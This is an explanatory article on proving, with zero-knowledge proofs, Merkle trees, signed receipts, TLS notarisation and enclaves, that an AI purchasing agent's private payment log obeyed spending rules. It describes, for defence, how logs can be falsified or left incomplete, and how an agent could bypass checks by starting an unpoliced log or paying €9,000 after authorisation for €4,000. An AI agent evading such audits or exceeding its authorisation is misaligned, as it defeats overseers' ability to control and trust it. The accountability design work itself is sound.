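# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI agent's private action log obeyed a rule

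## The problem and the cryptographic tools

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Cryptographers devised such proofs in the 1980s. One recent use concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions for someone, such as paying an invoice or calling another firm's software. An agent's operator, the person or firm that runs it, holds an action log with one entry for each action, in order. The operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outsider that the log obeys a rule while keeping the log private.

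Suppose a firm's purchasing agent makes 1,000 payments in a month under three rules: no single payment may exceed €5,000, the month's total may not exceed €400,000, and every payee must be on a list of 200 approved suppliers. The cap on single payments alone would let the agent spend €5 million, and limits on amounts would not stop it from paying a supplier that isn't on the list. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives a similar example. If a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, a cheaper quote from another seller falls outside the approval, even though it fits the card's limit. Agents that can make payments are already on the market. In July 2026 the payments company Corpay introduced a product that lets trusted AI agents create and use virtual cards within existing payment controls (Bacudo, *Corpay adds AI agents to spend management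 platform*, 2026).

Clients, trading partners, insurers and regulators might all want to know whether the agent kept to its rules. A client who reimburses the purchases would want to know that the money went to approved suppliers, and a trading partner may have written the spending cap into a contract. Insurers also have money at stake. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards lose their effect. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes cyber insurers already working on their terms. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) sets out what Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects of firms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. According to *FCA sets out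 expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money at speed and scale.

The operator could let others check whether the agent obeyed the rule by handing over the log, but the log shows which suppliers the operator uses, what each one charges and how much the operator buys. A supplier who read it would learn its rivals' prices, and a client might go straight to the suppliers next time. Data-protection law gives another reason to withhold entries about identifiable people. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) cites the European rule that personal data must be limited to what the purpose requires. The operator has the least reason to keep the log from a regulator, who can often demand it and keep it confidential.

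### Before a payment, or after the month

People often confuse two tasks: showing before a payment goes out that the rules allow it, and showing after the month ends that the whole log followed the rules.

Checking a payment before it is made needs no cryptography if the checker may see the payment. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, every action must pass eight checks before it runs, including a per-transaction limit, a list of permitted addresses and a budget. An action that fails goes to a person's device for approval. Proofs are useful when the checker should not see the details. In Gopalakrishna's case study, a trading agent wants to place a client's order of $7.35 million under a cap of $10 million. It sends the agent in charge of risk a proof that the order is within the cap, and the risk agent learns nothing else about the order. The design in *Cryptographic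 certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise attaches a certificate to one proposed action. The certificate identifies the policy and the action and includes a proof that private data satisfying the policy exist.

A thousand such certificates do not prove that the agent obeyed the rule over the whole month. Each payment could be in order while the total exceeded €400,000, unless the checker also kept a running total. A permitted payment may also have failed or gone out twice. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a request satisfies a policy, evidence of what the agent then executed, and evidence that lets an auditor trace events afterwards. It treats the gap between the request that passed the check and the action that followed as an open problem.

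A month-end proof, by contrast, cannot prevent violations. If the agent overspent, the money is already gone, and the operator cannot produce the proof. But a month-end proof can cover totals, and it can take minutes or hours to compute because it doesn't delay any payments. The client and the insurer also want evidence about the finished month, and the tools below are mainly used to provide it.

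### Fixing the log

A log's contents must be fixed before anyone can prove something about them. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one payment by one cent produces an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover a hard-to-guess input from its hash.

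The last condition matters because payments are easy to guess. With 200 possible payees and amounts in cents up to €5,000, an entry that holds a payee and an amount has at most 200 × 500,000 = 100 million possible contents. A laptop can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. The operator therefore adds a salt, a random value, to each entry before hashing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit system for sealed court orders in which the salt is a random 256-bit string, which has too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

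The salted hash is a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the data it fixes (hiding) and prevents the operator from later substituting a different payment (binding). Pedersen commitments, another kind, suit amounts well. To commit to an amount v, the operator picks a random r and computes C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Adding two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two amounts, so an outsider could add up 1,000 commitments to get a commitment to the month's total without learning the total. The operator would still have to provide a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two bounds.

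One commitment per payment is clumsy to publish. A Merkle tree reduces a whole list to one hash, the Merkle root. With four entries e1 to e4 and their salts s1 to s4 it looks like this, where H stands for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings:

```
                     root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
                    /                   \
         h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)         h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
          /          \             /          \
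  h1 = H(e1‖s1) h2 = H(e2‖s2) h3 = H(e3‖s3) h4 = H(e4‖s4)
```

Suppose the operator has published the root and must later show that e3 is in the log. It hands over e3, s3, h4 and h12. The checker computes h3, then h34, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. With four entries, the proof needs two extra hashes. With 1,000 payments it needs ten, or 320 bytes, because a tree ten levels deep holds up to 1,024 entries. Browsers already rely on Merkle trees through Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same idea to the actions of agents and cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. The list of 200 suppliers can have its own tree, eight levels deep.

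A hash chain is simpler. Each new value is the hash of the previous value joined to the new entry, so the last value depends on everything before it. Gopalakrishna's gateway keeps its audit record this way, and when Gopalakrishna edited an old entry as a test, the chain no longer matched. A chain suits a log that grows all month, but it is inefficient for showing that a single entry belongs to the log, because the checker must recompute every link from that entry to the end, up to 999 here.

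### What the operator proves

The rule must be written as a predicate, which means it is precise enough for a computation over the log to return true or false. All three of the purchasing agent's rules are predicates, but "sensible purchases only" is not. A programmer, or a tool called a compiler, rewrites the predicate as a set of equations called a circuit. Each equation is a constraint. For instance, the constraint b × (b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and with enough such constraints one can write an amount in binary and compare it with a limit.

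Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe the public numbers in the equations as what the verifier (whoever checks) may know, and the private numbers as what the prover (here, the operator) must know but should not disclose. In the purchasing case, the public inputs are the Merkle root of the log, the two limits and the root of the supplier list. The private data that satisfies the circuit, which cryptographers call the witness, consists of the 1,000 payments with their salts and the positions of the payees in the supplier tree. The statement to be proved is roughly: "I know 1,000 entries that hash to this root, none above €5,000, with a sum of at most €400,000, and each payee is on the list with that root." The verifier also learns whatever this statement implies. For example, if the number of payments is public, the verifier can work out that the average payment was at most €400.

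Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, give the standard requirements for such a proof:

- Completeness: if the witness satisfies the statement and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover gets it accepted, except with negligible probability.
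- Zero knowledge: a program that sees only the public input, called a simulator, can produce conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones.

A probability is negligible if, as the security parameter λ (roughly, the key length) grows, it eventually falls below 1/λᵏ for every fixed k. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and strict authors call the output of these systems "arguments" instead of "proofs".

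Soundness as just defined is too weak for a hashed log. A hash maps long logs to 32 bytes, so a vast number of different logs share any given root, and at least one of them almost surely obeys the rules. An operator whose agent overspent could therefore still truthfully claim that such a log exists. The proof has to show that the operator *knows* such a log. Since nobody can find a second log with the same root, the log the operator knows must be the one behind the commitment. The final "knowledge" in zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) refers to this requirement. A zk-SNARK is also short, quick to check and needs no exchange of messages.

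### A proof worked by hand

Schnorr's identification protocol is the classic way to prove knowledge of a secret number without revealing it. Gopalakrishna's appendix works through an example with numbers small enough for paper. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so exponents count modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. In a group this small, anyone can find the 7 by trying the eleven possible exponents. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where no ordinary computer could finish the search.

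1. The prover picks a random number, here w = 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, here e = 5.
3. The prover answers with z = w + e·x = 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks whether 2ᶻ equals a·yᵉ. On the left, 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also leaves 9. The verifier accepts.

The two sides agree because 2ᶻ is 2 to the power w + e·x, which is 2ʷ times e copies of 2ˣ.

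To see why this convinces, imagine that the verifier had sent e = 6 after the same a = 8. The right answer would have been 3 + 42 = 45, which leaves 1. Now compare the two answers. They differ by 5 − 1 = 4 while the challenges differ by 5 − 6 = −1, so x = −4, and modulo 11 that is 7. Anyone able to answer two different challenges for one value of a therefore has the means to compute the secret. A prover who lacks the secret can prepare for one challenge at most, and succeeds here with a chance of 1 in 11. In a group of realistic size the chance is negligible. (The same sum shows why the prover must never use w twice: two answers give the secret away.)

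The transcript of the conversation is the three numbers 8, 5 and 5. It reveals nothing about the 7, because someone who doesn't know the 7 can produce the same transcript by working backwards. They first choose z = 5 and e = 5, then solve the verifier's equation for a, which gives 2⁵ divided by 13⁵, or 9 divided by 4 modulo 23. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 1, and 9 × 6 = 54 leaves 8, so a = 8, as in the real conversation. There are 121 valid transcripts, from eleven choices of w and eleven of e, and the backwards method produces each of them exactly as often as a real conversation does. A verifier who draws the challenge at random therefore learns only what it could have produced alone.

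The verifier was convinced because the prover sent a before receiving the challenge. A third party who sees only the transcript cannot confirm that order, so the transcript is useless as evidence in a later dispute. The exchange also requires both sides to be online. Fiat and Shamir removed both difficulties in 1986. In their method, the prover computes the challenge e as the hash of the public values and a, then publishes the whole proof as one file. A forger can no longer choose e first, because e depends on a through a function whose output nobody can control. (In the toy group, a forger could still try about eleven values of a until the hash matched the chosen e.) The security argument treats the hash as a truly random function.

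Gopalakrishna stresses that the hash must cover the entire statement and its context. For the purchasing log, that means the root, the limits and the supplier list. It makes sense to include the month and the recipient too, because otherwise the operator could present March's proof again in April.

The simpler of Gopalakrishna's two provers shows that a spending limit was obeyed almost entirely through proofs of knowledge of an exponent. It splits the amount into binary digits, commits to each digit, and uses a linked pair of Schnorr proofs to show that each one is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Because the number of digits is fixed, the amount must lie in a known range. A second set of digits, for the difference between the cap and the amount, shows that the difference is not negative.

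### Setups, virtual machines and enclaves

General-purpose proof systems handle whole circuits, and some of them require a trusted setup, a one-time generation of parameters from secret randomness. Anyone who keeps the randomness can forge proofs. An operator who ran the setup alone could forge a proof that a month with €600,000 of spending stayed under the €400,000 cap. Usually, several parties generate the parameters jointly, which makes forgery impossible as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its share. For the purchasing agent, the client and the insurer could each take part. Other proof systems need no trusted setup, but their proofs are generally longer.

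With a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine), the operator doesn't have to write the three checks as equations. The programmer writes them as an ordinary program, which loops over the payments and adds them up, and the zkVM proves that this program ran correctly on the hidden log and returned "true".

An enclave serves a similar purpose. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The operator loads the checking program and the log into the enclave, which issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran there. The verifier then relies on the chip's maker instead of on mathematics. Gopalakrishna notes that the attestation identifies the program but does not by itself certify what data the program received.

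### From theorems to secret records

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea of measuring what a proof gives away. It replaced the written proof with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions, and it counted as knowledge only what the verifier could not have computed alone. In the paper's example, a reporter who could make up the same conversation with a police officer at home has no reason to call. A dishonest verifier might choose its questions to extract something useful, so the paper's main protocol makes the verifier show that it already knows the answer to its own question. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) then showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a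 computer can check quickly given the right evidence. The statement that an agent obeyed a spending rule is in NP, because a computer with the log can check it by adding up the amounts.

Later work dealt with secret records. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed cryptographic accountability for laws that are themselves classified. Frankle and colleagues studied a more ordinary case, the court orders that American police use to obtain users' data from technology companies. These orders are often sealed because a target who learned of one could wreck the investigation, but this means the public can hardly tell whether the police stay within them. In their design, the judge posts a commitment to each order on an append-only public ledger. The police post a commitment to each request for data, with a zero-knowledge argument that the request matches an order.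 The company does the same for the data it hands over.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed several arguments. One shows that the prover knows what is inside a commitment. Another shows that two commitments hold the same thing, such as the e-mail address in the order and the one in the request. Since that reveals which order the police relied on, a third version shows only that the content matches some order among up to 1,000, much as the purchasing firm wants to show that a payee is one of 200 suppliers without saying which. Each argument took 287 bytes. Based on tests on a machine with 16 processor cores, the police would need between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make one, and a member of the public would need between a few milliseconds and about a third of a second to check it. These arguments compare short messages, a far smaller computation than a sum over 1,000 payments,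 but both tasks use hashes, a circuit and a trusted setup. Frankle and colleagues would have had several courts and other public bodies carry out the setup together.

They describe their approach as entirely retrospective, unlike measures such as access control that prevent violations, and say it could also be used for public spending on sensitive purposes. Most of their analysis assumes correct logging, and they write that no technical means alone can force a log to match events. The police and the company each see what the other does and could report a false entry, but if the two collude, they can leave the ledger empty or fill it with consistent false entries.

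## Committing to a log that is authentic and complete

In the court-order design of Frankle and colleagues, the police and the company had to collude to fill the ledger with false entries, but an operator that alone keeps its agent's log can falsify it without help. A careful commitment procedure adds little overhead and prevents many other ways to cheat, but detecting an entry that was false or missing from the start requires evidence from outside the log.

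### Recording and publishing the entries

The operator of the purchasing agent could prepare its log in five steps:

1. Encode every payment in one canonical format, so that each payment corresponds to exactly one string of bytes. If the format merely joined the payee's number to the amount, payee 12 with €3,500 and payee 123 with €500 would both become "123500". The operator could commit to one payment and later claim the other.
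2. Number the entries from 1 without gaps, and put the number inside the entry. The operator must then prove the rules for entries 1 to 1,000, each counted once, and cannot drop an inconvenient entry from the sum.
3. Add a fresh salt to each entry and hash the result. The salt keeps outsiders from guessing the payments.
4. Build the Merkle tree, with different markers for entries and for inner nodes. Otherwise the operator could pass off an inner node as an entry.
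5. Sign the root together with the date and the number of entries, and publish it on a fixed schedule, before anyone asks for a proof. The operator can then neither disown the root nor rewrite the log to suit the question.

*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) sorts the fields by name, puts each text value's length before it, and gives integers a fixed number of bytes. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) uses JSON, a common text format for data, with sorted field names and no spaces.

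Both designs hash the contents of an action without a salt, so someone could guess the purchasing agent's short entries and check each guess against the hash. The prototype built by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández adds a random value when it commits to the agent's identity, but it hashes the agent's plan without one. Each entry also needs its own salt. If all 1,000 shared one, the operator would reveal it by opening a single entry in a dispute, and the other side could then guess the remaining 999. The operator can derive the salts from one secret key and the entry numbers, as long as it never discloses the key.

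The markers in step 4 can be single bytes. Srivastava puts the byte 0x00 in front of each entry and 0x01 in front of each inner node before hashing, as Certificate Transparency does. Srivastava also fills an incomplete tree by repeating the last entry. A tree for 1,000 payments has 1,024 places, so the last payment would occupy 25 of them, and the root would be the same as if the agent had made that payment 25 times. The entry numbers and the signed count remove this ambiguity.

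The timing in step 5 matters because an operator who publishes a root only on request already knows which payment the client suspects, and can fabricate a log that shows no violation. A hash chain and signatures don't prevent this because, as Dembowski points out, anyone who holds the signing key and can write to the file can recompute and re-sign the entire history. The draft suggests three remedies: posting a hash to an outside append-only log at the end of each session, having a separately controlled service also sign each record, or posting to a public blockchain. Srivastava posts a root to a blockchain every 60 seconds by default, and each posting incurs a fee. The purchasing agent makes about 33 payments a day, so a daily root might be enough, although the operator could still change the day's entries until the root is posted that evening. A fixed schedule makes a missing root easy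 to notice and prevents the operator from later moving a payment from 31 March into April.

The operator could also sign two roots for the same day and show one to the client and the other to the insurer. Each would pass every check on its own. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) address this problem for logs of access to personal records in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*. In one of their two prototypes, users and auditors compare the signed roots they have received, which is called gossip. Two different roots signed by the operator for the same day prove that it cheated. The log software can also produce a short proof that today's tree extends yesterday's without changing old entries. These checks work only if the recipients compare roots, which is a reason to publish the root in one place that everybody reads.

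### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the agent makes a €9,000 payment, which exceeds the €5,000 cap and brings the month's total to €402,000, above the €400,000 limit. If the operator leaves the payment out, the log holds 999 entries totaling €393,000. If the operator enters it as €900, the log holds 1,000 entries totaling €393,900. In both cases the operator can follow all five steps and produce a valid proof that no payment exceeds €5,000 and that the total is below €400,000, because the proof covers only the values the root commits to.

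The missing payment violates log completeness, which requires every action to appear in the log. The false amount violates source integrity, which requires each entry to match what happened in the outside system, here the bank. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a log covers an action and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that records a payment without the amount would cover the action but couldn't be used to check a spending limit.

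*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an operator's own records can never establish that every action of its agent obeyed a rule. The proof compares two possible months. In one, the agent makes only permitted payments. In the other, it makes the same payments plus a forbidden one, which the operator leaves out of the records. The records are identical, so any method that reads only these records must give the same verdict for both months. Either "obeyed" or "broken" would be wrong for one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the root don't change this, because they are also identical in both months. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help either, because the operator can compute the same proof in both.

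One reliable record of a €9,000 payment is enough to refute the claim, but supporting it requires a record that would have shown any forbidden payment. Zhao assumes that outside record keepers are accurate, which is a strong assumption in some of the cases below.

Zhao cites an experiment, reported in a preprint by Dai and colleagues, in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The chain revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

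### Evidence that the operator does not write

Each of the following remedies brings in another party, and each leaves the verifier with somebody to trust.

| Evidence | Reveals the omitted €9,000? | Reveals €9,000 entered as €900? | Whom or what the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts signed by payees | Yes, if the payee issues one and the verifier learns of it | Yes, if the receipt fixes the amount | The payees, and the public log that stores the receipts |
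| The bank's total | Yes | Yes, unless the operator inflates other entries to compensate | The bank, and the absence of other accounts |
| Proof of what the bank's website sent | Yes, if the page covers the whole month | Yes, with the same exception if the page shows only a total | The website, and whoever co-ran the connection |
| A prover at the bank | Yes, if it covers every payment | Yes | The bank and its software |
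| A gateway for all payments | Yes, if no payment can go around it | Yes | Whoever runs the gateway |

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public Merkle log. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash. Neither the agent nor the operator can forge a receipt, because they don't have the services' signing keys. On a laptop with a simulated log, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28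 to check, which is less than a second of computing for 1,000 payments, excluding network time.

Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, since services gain nothing by issuing receipts. A supplier colluding with the operator can sign a false receipt. The log can also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and each of the ten will pass every check. Figuera's possible remedies for such omissions are a signed statement from the log that its reply is complete, a download of the whole log, or the use of several logs at once. The purchasing agent would also have a privacy problem, because the receipt's header shows, unencrypted, which service signed it. A client who knew the token's hash could count the month's receipts without reading them, which helps against omissions, but would also learn which suppliers the operator uses.

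If the bank confirms from its existing records that there were 1,000 outgoing payments totaling €402,000, neither of the two false logs can match those figures. The bank could also sign a commitment to the total without revealing it, and the operator could prove that its log adds up to the same hidden number.

Matching totals don't prove that the log is accurate, though. Suppose the month's real total, with the €9,000 payment, was only €398,000. The operator could enter the payment as €4,900 and spread the missing €4,100 over other entries, and both the total and the number of payments would still match the bank's. Comparing the records entry by entry exposes this, and Zhao recommends checking that every debit has a log entry and vice versa. The agent should also have its own account. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an auditor finds an e-mail that is missing from the agent's log but cannot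 tell who sent it, because others may have used the same account. Comparing the log with one bank's records also won't reveal payments the agent makes from a card or wallet the client doesn't know about.

### Proving what a website sent

Even if the bank won't provide a special signature, the operator can prove what the bank's ordinary website sent, but saving the page is not enough. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, gives both ends the same session key, so the operator could invent a statement, encrypt it with that key and present it as the bank's.

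DECO, a protocol that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, prevents this by splitting the key. The user and the verifier set up the connection together in a two-party computation, a method that lets two parties compute a result while each keeps its own input secret. Neither holds the whole key, so the user cannot forge the server's messages. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, with a notary in the verifier's place:

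1. The agent's side opens a connection to the target server.
2. The notary takes part in the encryption but cannot read the content.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The agent's side discloses selected parts, and the verifier checks them against the notary's signature.

The server needs no changes. IPTF, an Ethereum project, gives an example close to the purchasing case. An investor logs in to a brokerage this way and proves that their balance exceeds a threshold without revealing the exact balance.

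The client could act as verifier by joining a session in April in which the operator fetches the March statement. An insurer who examines the evidence in June was not in that session. As TLSNotary (2026) explains, anyone who was absent must rely on a notary to verify the session for them, and trust the notary not to help the operator forge a transcript. Using several notaries lowers that risk but complicates the protocol.

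Proxy mode, a variant that needs fewer resources, routes the traffic through the verifier's machine and skips the joint key setup. However, according to TLSNotary (2026), an attacker who controls the network between the verifier and the bank could redirect the connection to a fake server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* recommends the two-party mode when the stakes are high.

*πCreds* (2026) reports that several systems descended from DECO are in production. One of them, zkPass, runs in proxy mode by default. TLSNotary is older than DECO, and the DECO paper criticised it for working only with outdated versions of TLS. PSE, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, later took up TLSNotary to implement DECO's ideas (TLSNotary, 2025). PSE planned its first production-grade release for the second half of 2026.

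Overhead and compatibility limit what the operator can prove this way. According to EthSystems' *zk-TLS*, the two-party mode has about ten times the delay and bandwidth use of a direct connection. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive when the proof has to cover an entire query and response. A page that shows the month's total and the number of payments is therefore much more practical to prove than a list of 1,000 payments. IPTF adds that current software supports only TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3, so it may not work with some banks' sites. The proof would also certify any false data the website served. This is a small worry with a large bank, but an operator who runs its own "supplier portal" could make it display anything.

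### Provers at the source and gateways

Gopalakrishna prefers to place the prover next to the system that holds the authoritative record. The agent then never handles the amount, and the source system signs the commitment. If the source cannot host a prover, it can sign the data it returns to the agent, which is less secure because the agent sees the amount. Gopalakrishna mainly considers a single company whose agents may be compromised but whose databases can be trusted. The purchasing agent's client may suspect the operator, so the prover would have to run at the bank or the card issuer rather than beside the operator's own accounting system.

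A gateway deals with omissions by holding the only means of payment. The agent has no bank credentials, so it sends each request to the gateway, which records the payment and carries it out. The bank must refuse requests that arrive by any other route because, as Gopalakrishna notes, a proof system cannot constrain an endpoint that can be reached without a proof. Such routes are easy to overlook. Dembowski warns that an agent can bypass the draft's own checks by starting a new log with no policy attached. If the operator controls the gateway, it is still writing its own records, so a client would want the bank or an outside firm to run the gateway.

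### Binding an attestation to a proof

An enclave offers another way to connect a committed amount with its source. If the operator simply sends the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof side by side, however, it can swap one of them. It could run the approved program on a harmless payment, keep the attestation and attach it to a proof about an amount it made up. In August 2026 Gopalakrishna published a construction that ties each to the other:

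1. The gateway issues a nonce, a random value for one-time use.
2. The program in the enclave reads the amount from the source and commits to it.
3. The program requests an attestation and puts a hash into it. The hash covers the commitment, the rule's identifier and version, the nonce and a reference to the payment, so the attestation fits no other payment.
4. The program hashes the finished attestation and includes that hash in the data from which it computes the proof's Fiat–Shamir challenge. The proof then fails if someone presents it with a different attestation.
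5. The gateway traces the attestation to its root of trust, normally a key of the hardware's maker or the cloud provider. It compares the program's fingerprint with the approved one, checks the nonce, recomputes the hash from step 3, verifies the proof and enters the attestation's hash in the audit log.

The attestation and the proof must share one nonce. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. The team that signs the spending rule also signs the fingerprint of the approved program, so a compromised agent cannot substitute its own program or raise the spending cap.

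Gopalakrishna implemented the construction but tested it only against a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive, so the tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who controls the machine. They do show that the parts work together, since matching pairs pass and the gateway rejects a request at whichever check fails. In an early version, every proof failed if no one had registered a fingerprint, because the prover still sent an attestation that the gateway did not expect. Gopalakrishna has not measured how long a real certificate chain takes to check, or how much overhead an attestation of several kilobytes adds to a 608-byte proof. Every rebuild of the program changes its fingerprint and requires a new approval.

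Real hardware would still not prove what data the program received. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no disk or network of their own, so all their data passes through the host machine, which the operator controls in the purchasing case. When the program requests the amount from the bank, the host could reply "€900" itself. Gopalakrishna proposes ending the encrypted connection to the bank inside the enclave. The certificate that identifies the bank must be part of the fingerprinted program, so that the host cannot redirect the connection, and any bank password must go only to a program with a valid attestation. The host could then delay or block the data but not alter it. Gopalakrishna specifies this arrangement but has not measured it. It also covers only one amount at a time, so it would not detect a payment that the operator never submits unless the program fetches the complete bank statement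 and checks the whole log against it.

CCTI is also working on the same gap, by developing attestations that bind data to their sources. The research centre was announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Authorised and executed requests

A log can also be wrong because it records what the agent received permission to do instead of what it did. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (September 2026) make this point about proofs of authorisation. Let q_auth be the request in the proof and q_exec the request that the agent's software later executes. A valid proof shows that q_auth satisfies the policy, but not that q_exec = q_auth.

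Their reason is that the prover evaluates the circuit on a committed copy of the request when it makes the proof, so the circuit has no access to the software when it later executes the request. An agent could prove that a €4,000 payment to an approved supplier obeys the rule, receive permission, and then send €9,000.

Circumstances can also change while the request stays the same. Between the check and the payment, the firm may remove the supplier from the list, or other payments may use up the month's budget. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Proving an agent's whole plan once is faster than proving each step, but more can change before the last step runs.

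Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that closing the gap requires a trusted mechanism at the moment of execution, such as an enclave or a receipt. If a gateway carried out exactly the request it had checked, one would still have to trust the gateway to be honest. Zhao gives an invented example of what good evidence of execution might look like. An authorisation server records that a person approved an e-mail to a certain recipient with a certain attachment. Four seconds later the mail gateway, which other people run, records a delivery to the same recipient and computes the attachment's hash for itself, and this matches the hash in the approval. For the purchasing agent, this means the log should take its amounts from the bank's record of completed payments, because a log of approved requests would support only the claim that the agent had asked for permitted things.

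### Two precedents from finance

In 2018 Narula, Vasquez and Virza, in *zkLedger*, found a way to stop banks from hiding transactions from an auditor. The banks share a ledger in which every transaction is a row with an entry for every bank, including those that had no part in it. Suppose bank A pays B 5 million, and C then pays A 2 million:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B | −5 | +5 | 0 |
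| C pays A | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | −3 | +5 | −2 |

The ledger contains Pedersen commitments in place of the numbers, and a commitment to 0 looks like any other. To check bank A, the auditor adds up all the commitments in A's column and asks A to open the result. A cannot skip a row, because the auditor includes every one. The paying bank writes the whole row and must attach proofs that it has not invented or destroyed money or put false values in the other banks' columns. Each row gets longer as more banks join, so the design suits small groups. A bank that kept running totals could answer an auditor in under 10 milliseconds on a ledger of 100,000 transactions.

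The guarantee holds if the asset exists only on the ledger, because recording a transfer there is what makes it happen. If the purchasing agent paid in tokens of this kind, it could not make a payment without a ledger entry. With euros, the money leaves the bank account whether or not the operator logs the transfer, so the log could omit a payment.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a harder version of the problem, because they must show both that they hold enough coins and that they have counted everything they owe. An exchange can use coins' secret keys to prove that it controls those coins. But Narula and colleagues point out that under Provisions, an earlier protocol that also hides the amounts, an exchange could borrow keys from another holder, and several exchanges could present the same coins as their own.

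In March 2023, staff of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and give no meaningful assurance. The reports describe a crypto exchange's assets at a single moment, probably leave out what the exchange owes, and would not reveal that it had borrowed the assets for the report. In some engagements, the exchange's management chooses which procedures the outside firm performs. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023), Kraken, Crypto.com and Binance were among the exchanges that used such reports.

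Exchanges that also prove their liabilities commonly put every customer's balance into a Merkle tree and let customers check that their own balance is there. Some add a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden balances add up to the stated total and that none is negative, since a fictitious customer with a negative balance would shrink the total. Only an omitted customer can then notice the omission, and only by checking. Customers have a reason to check because the money is theirs. The purchasing agent's operator could let suppliers check its log in the same way, but the supplier who received the forbidden €9,000 has little reason to report a missing entry.

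## Turning a rule into a statement that can be proved

Circuits can only add and multiply whole numbers, so the operator must restate the purchasing agent's rules as arithmetic on the committed entries. Entry i of the log holds the payee's account xᵢ, the amount aᵢ in cents and the time tᵢ. The operator proves that it knows 1,000 entries, with their salts, for which every line below is true:

```
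entry i, hashed with its salt, is leaf i of the log's tree    for i = 1, ..., 1,000
0 ≤ a_i ≤ 500,000                                             for i = 1, ..., 1,000
a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_1000 ≤ 40,000,000
x_i is a leaf of the supplier tree                            for i = 1, ..., 1,000
```

The top line ties the statement to the published log. Without it, the operator could base the proof on 1,000 invented payments. The supplier tree should hold bank account numbers instead of names, because a circuit would treat "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" as different payees, and a fraudster could put an approved supplier's name on a payment to another account.

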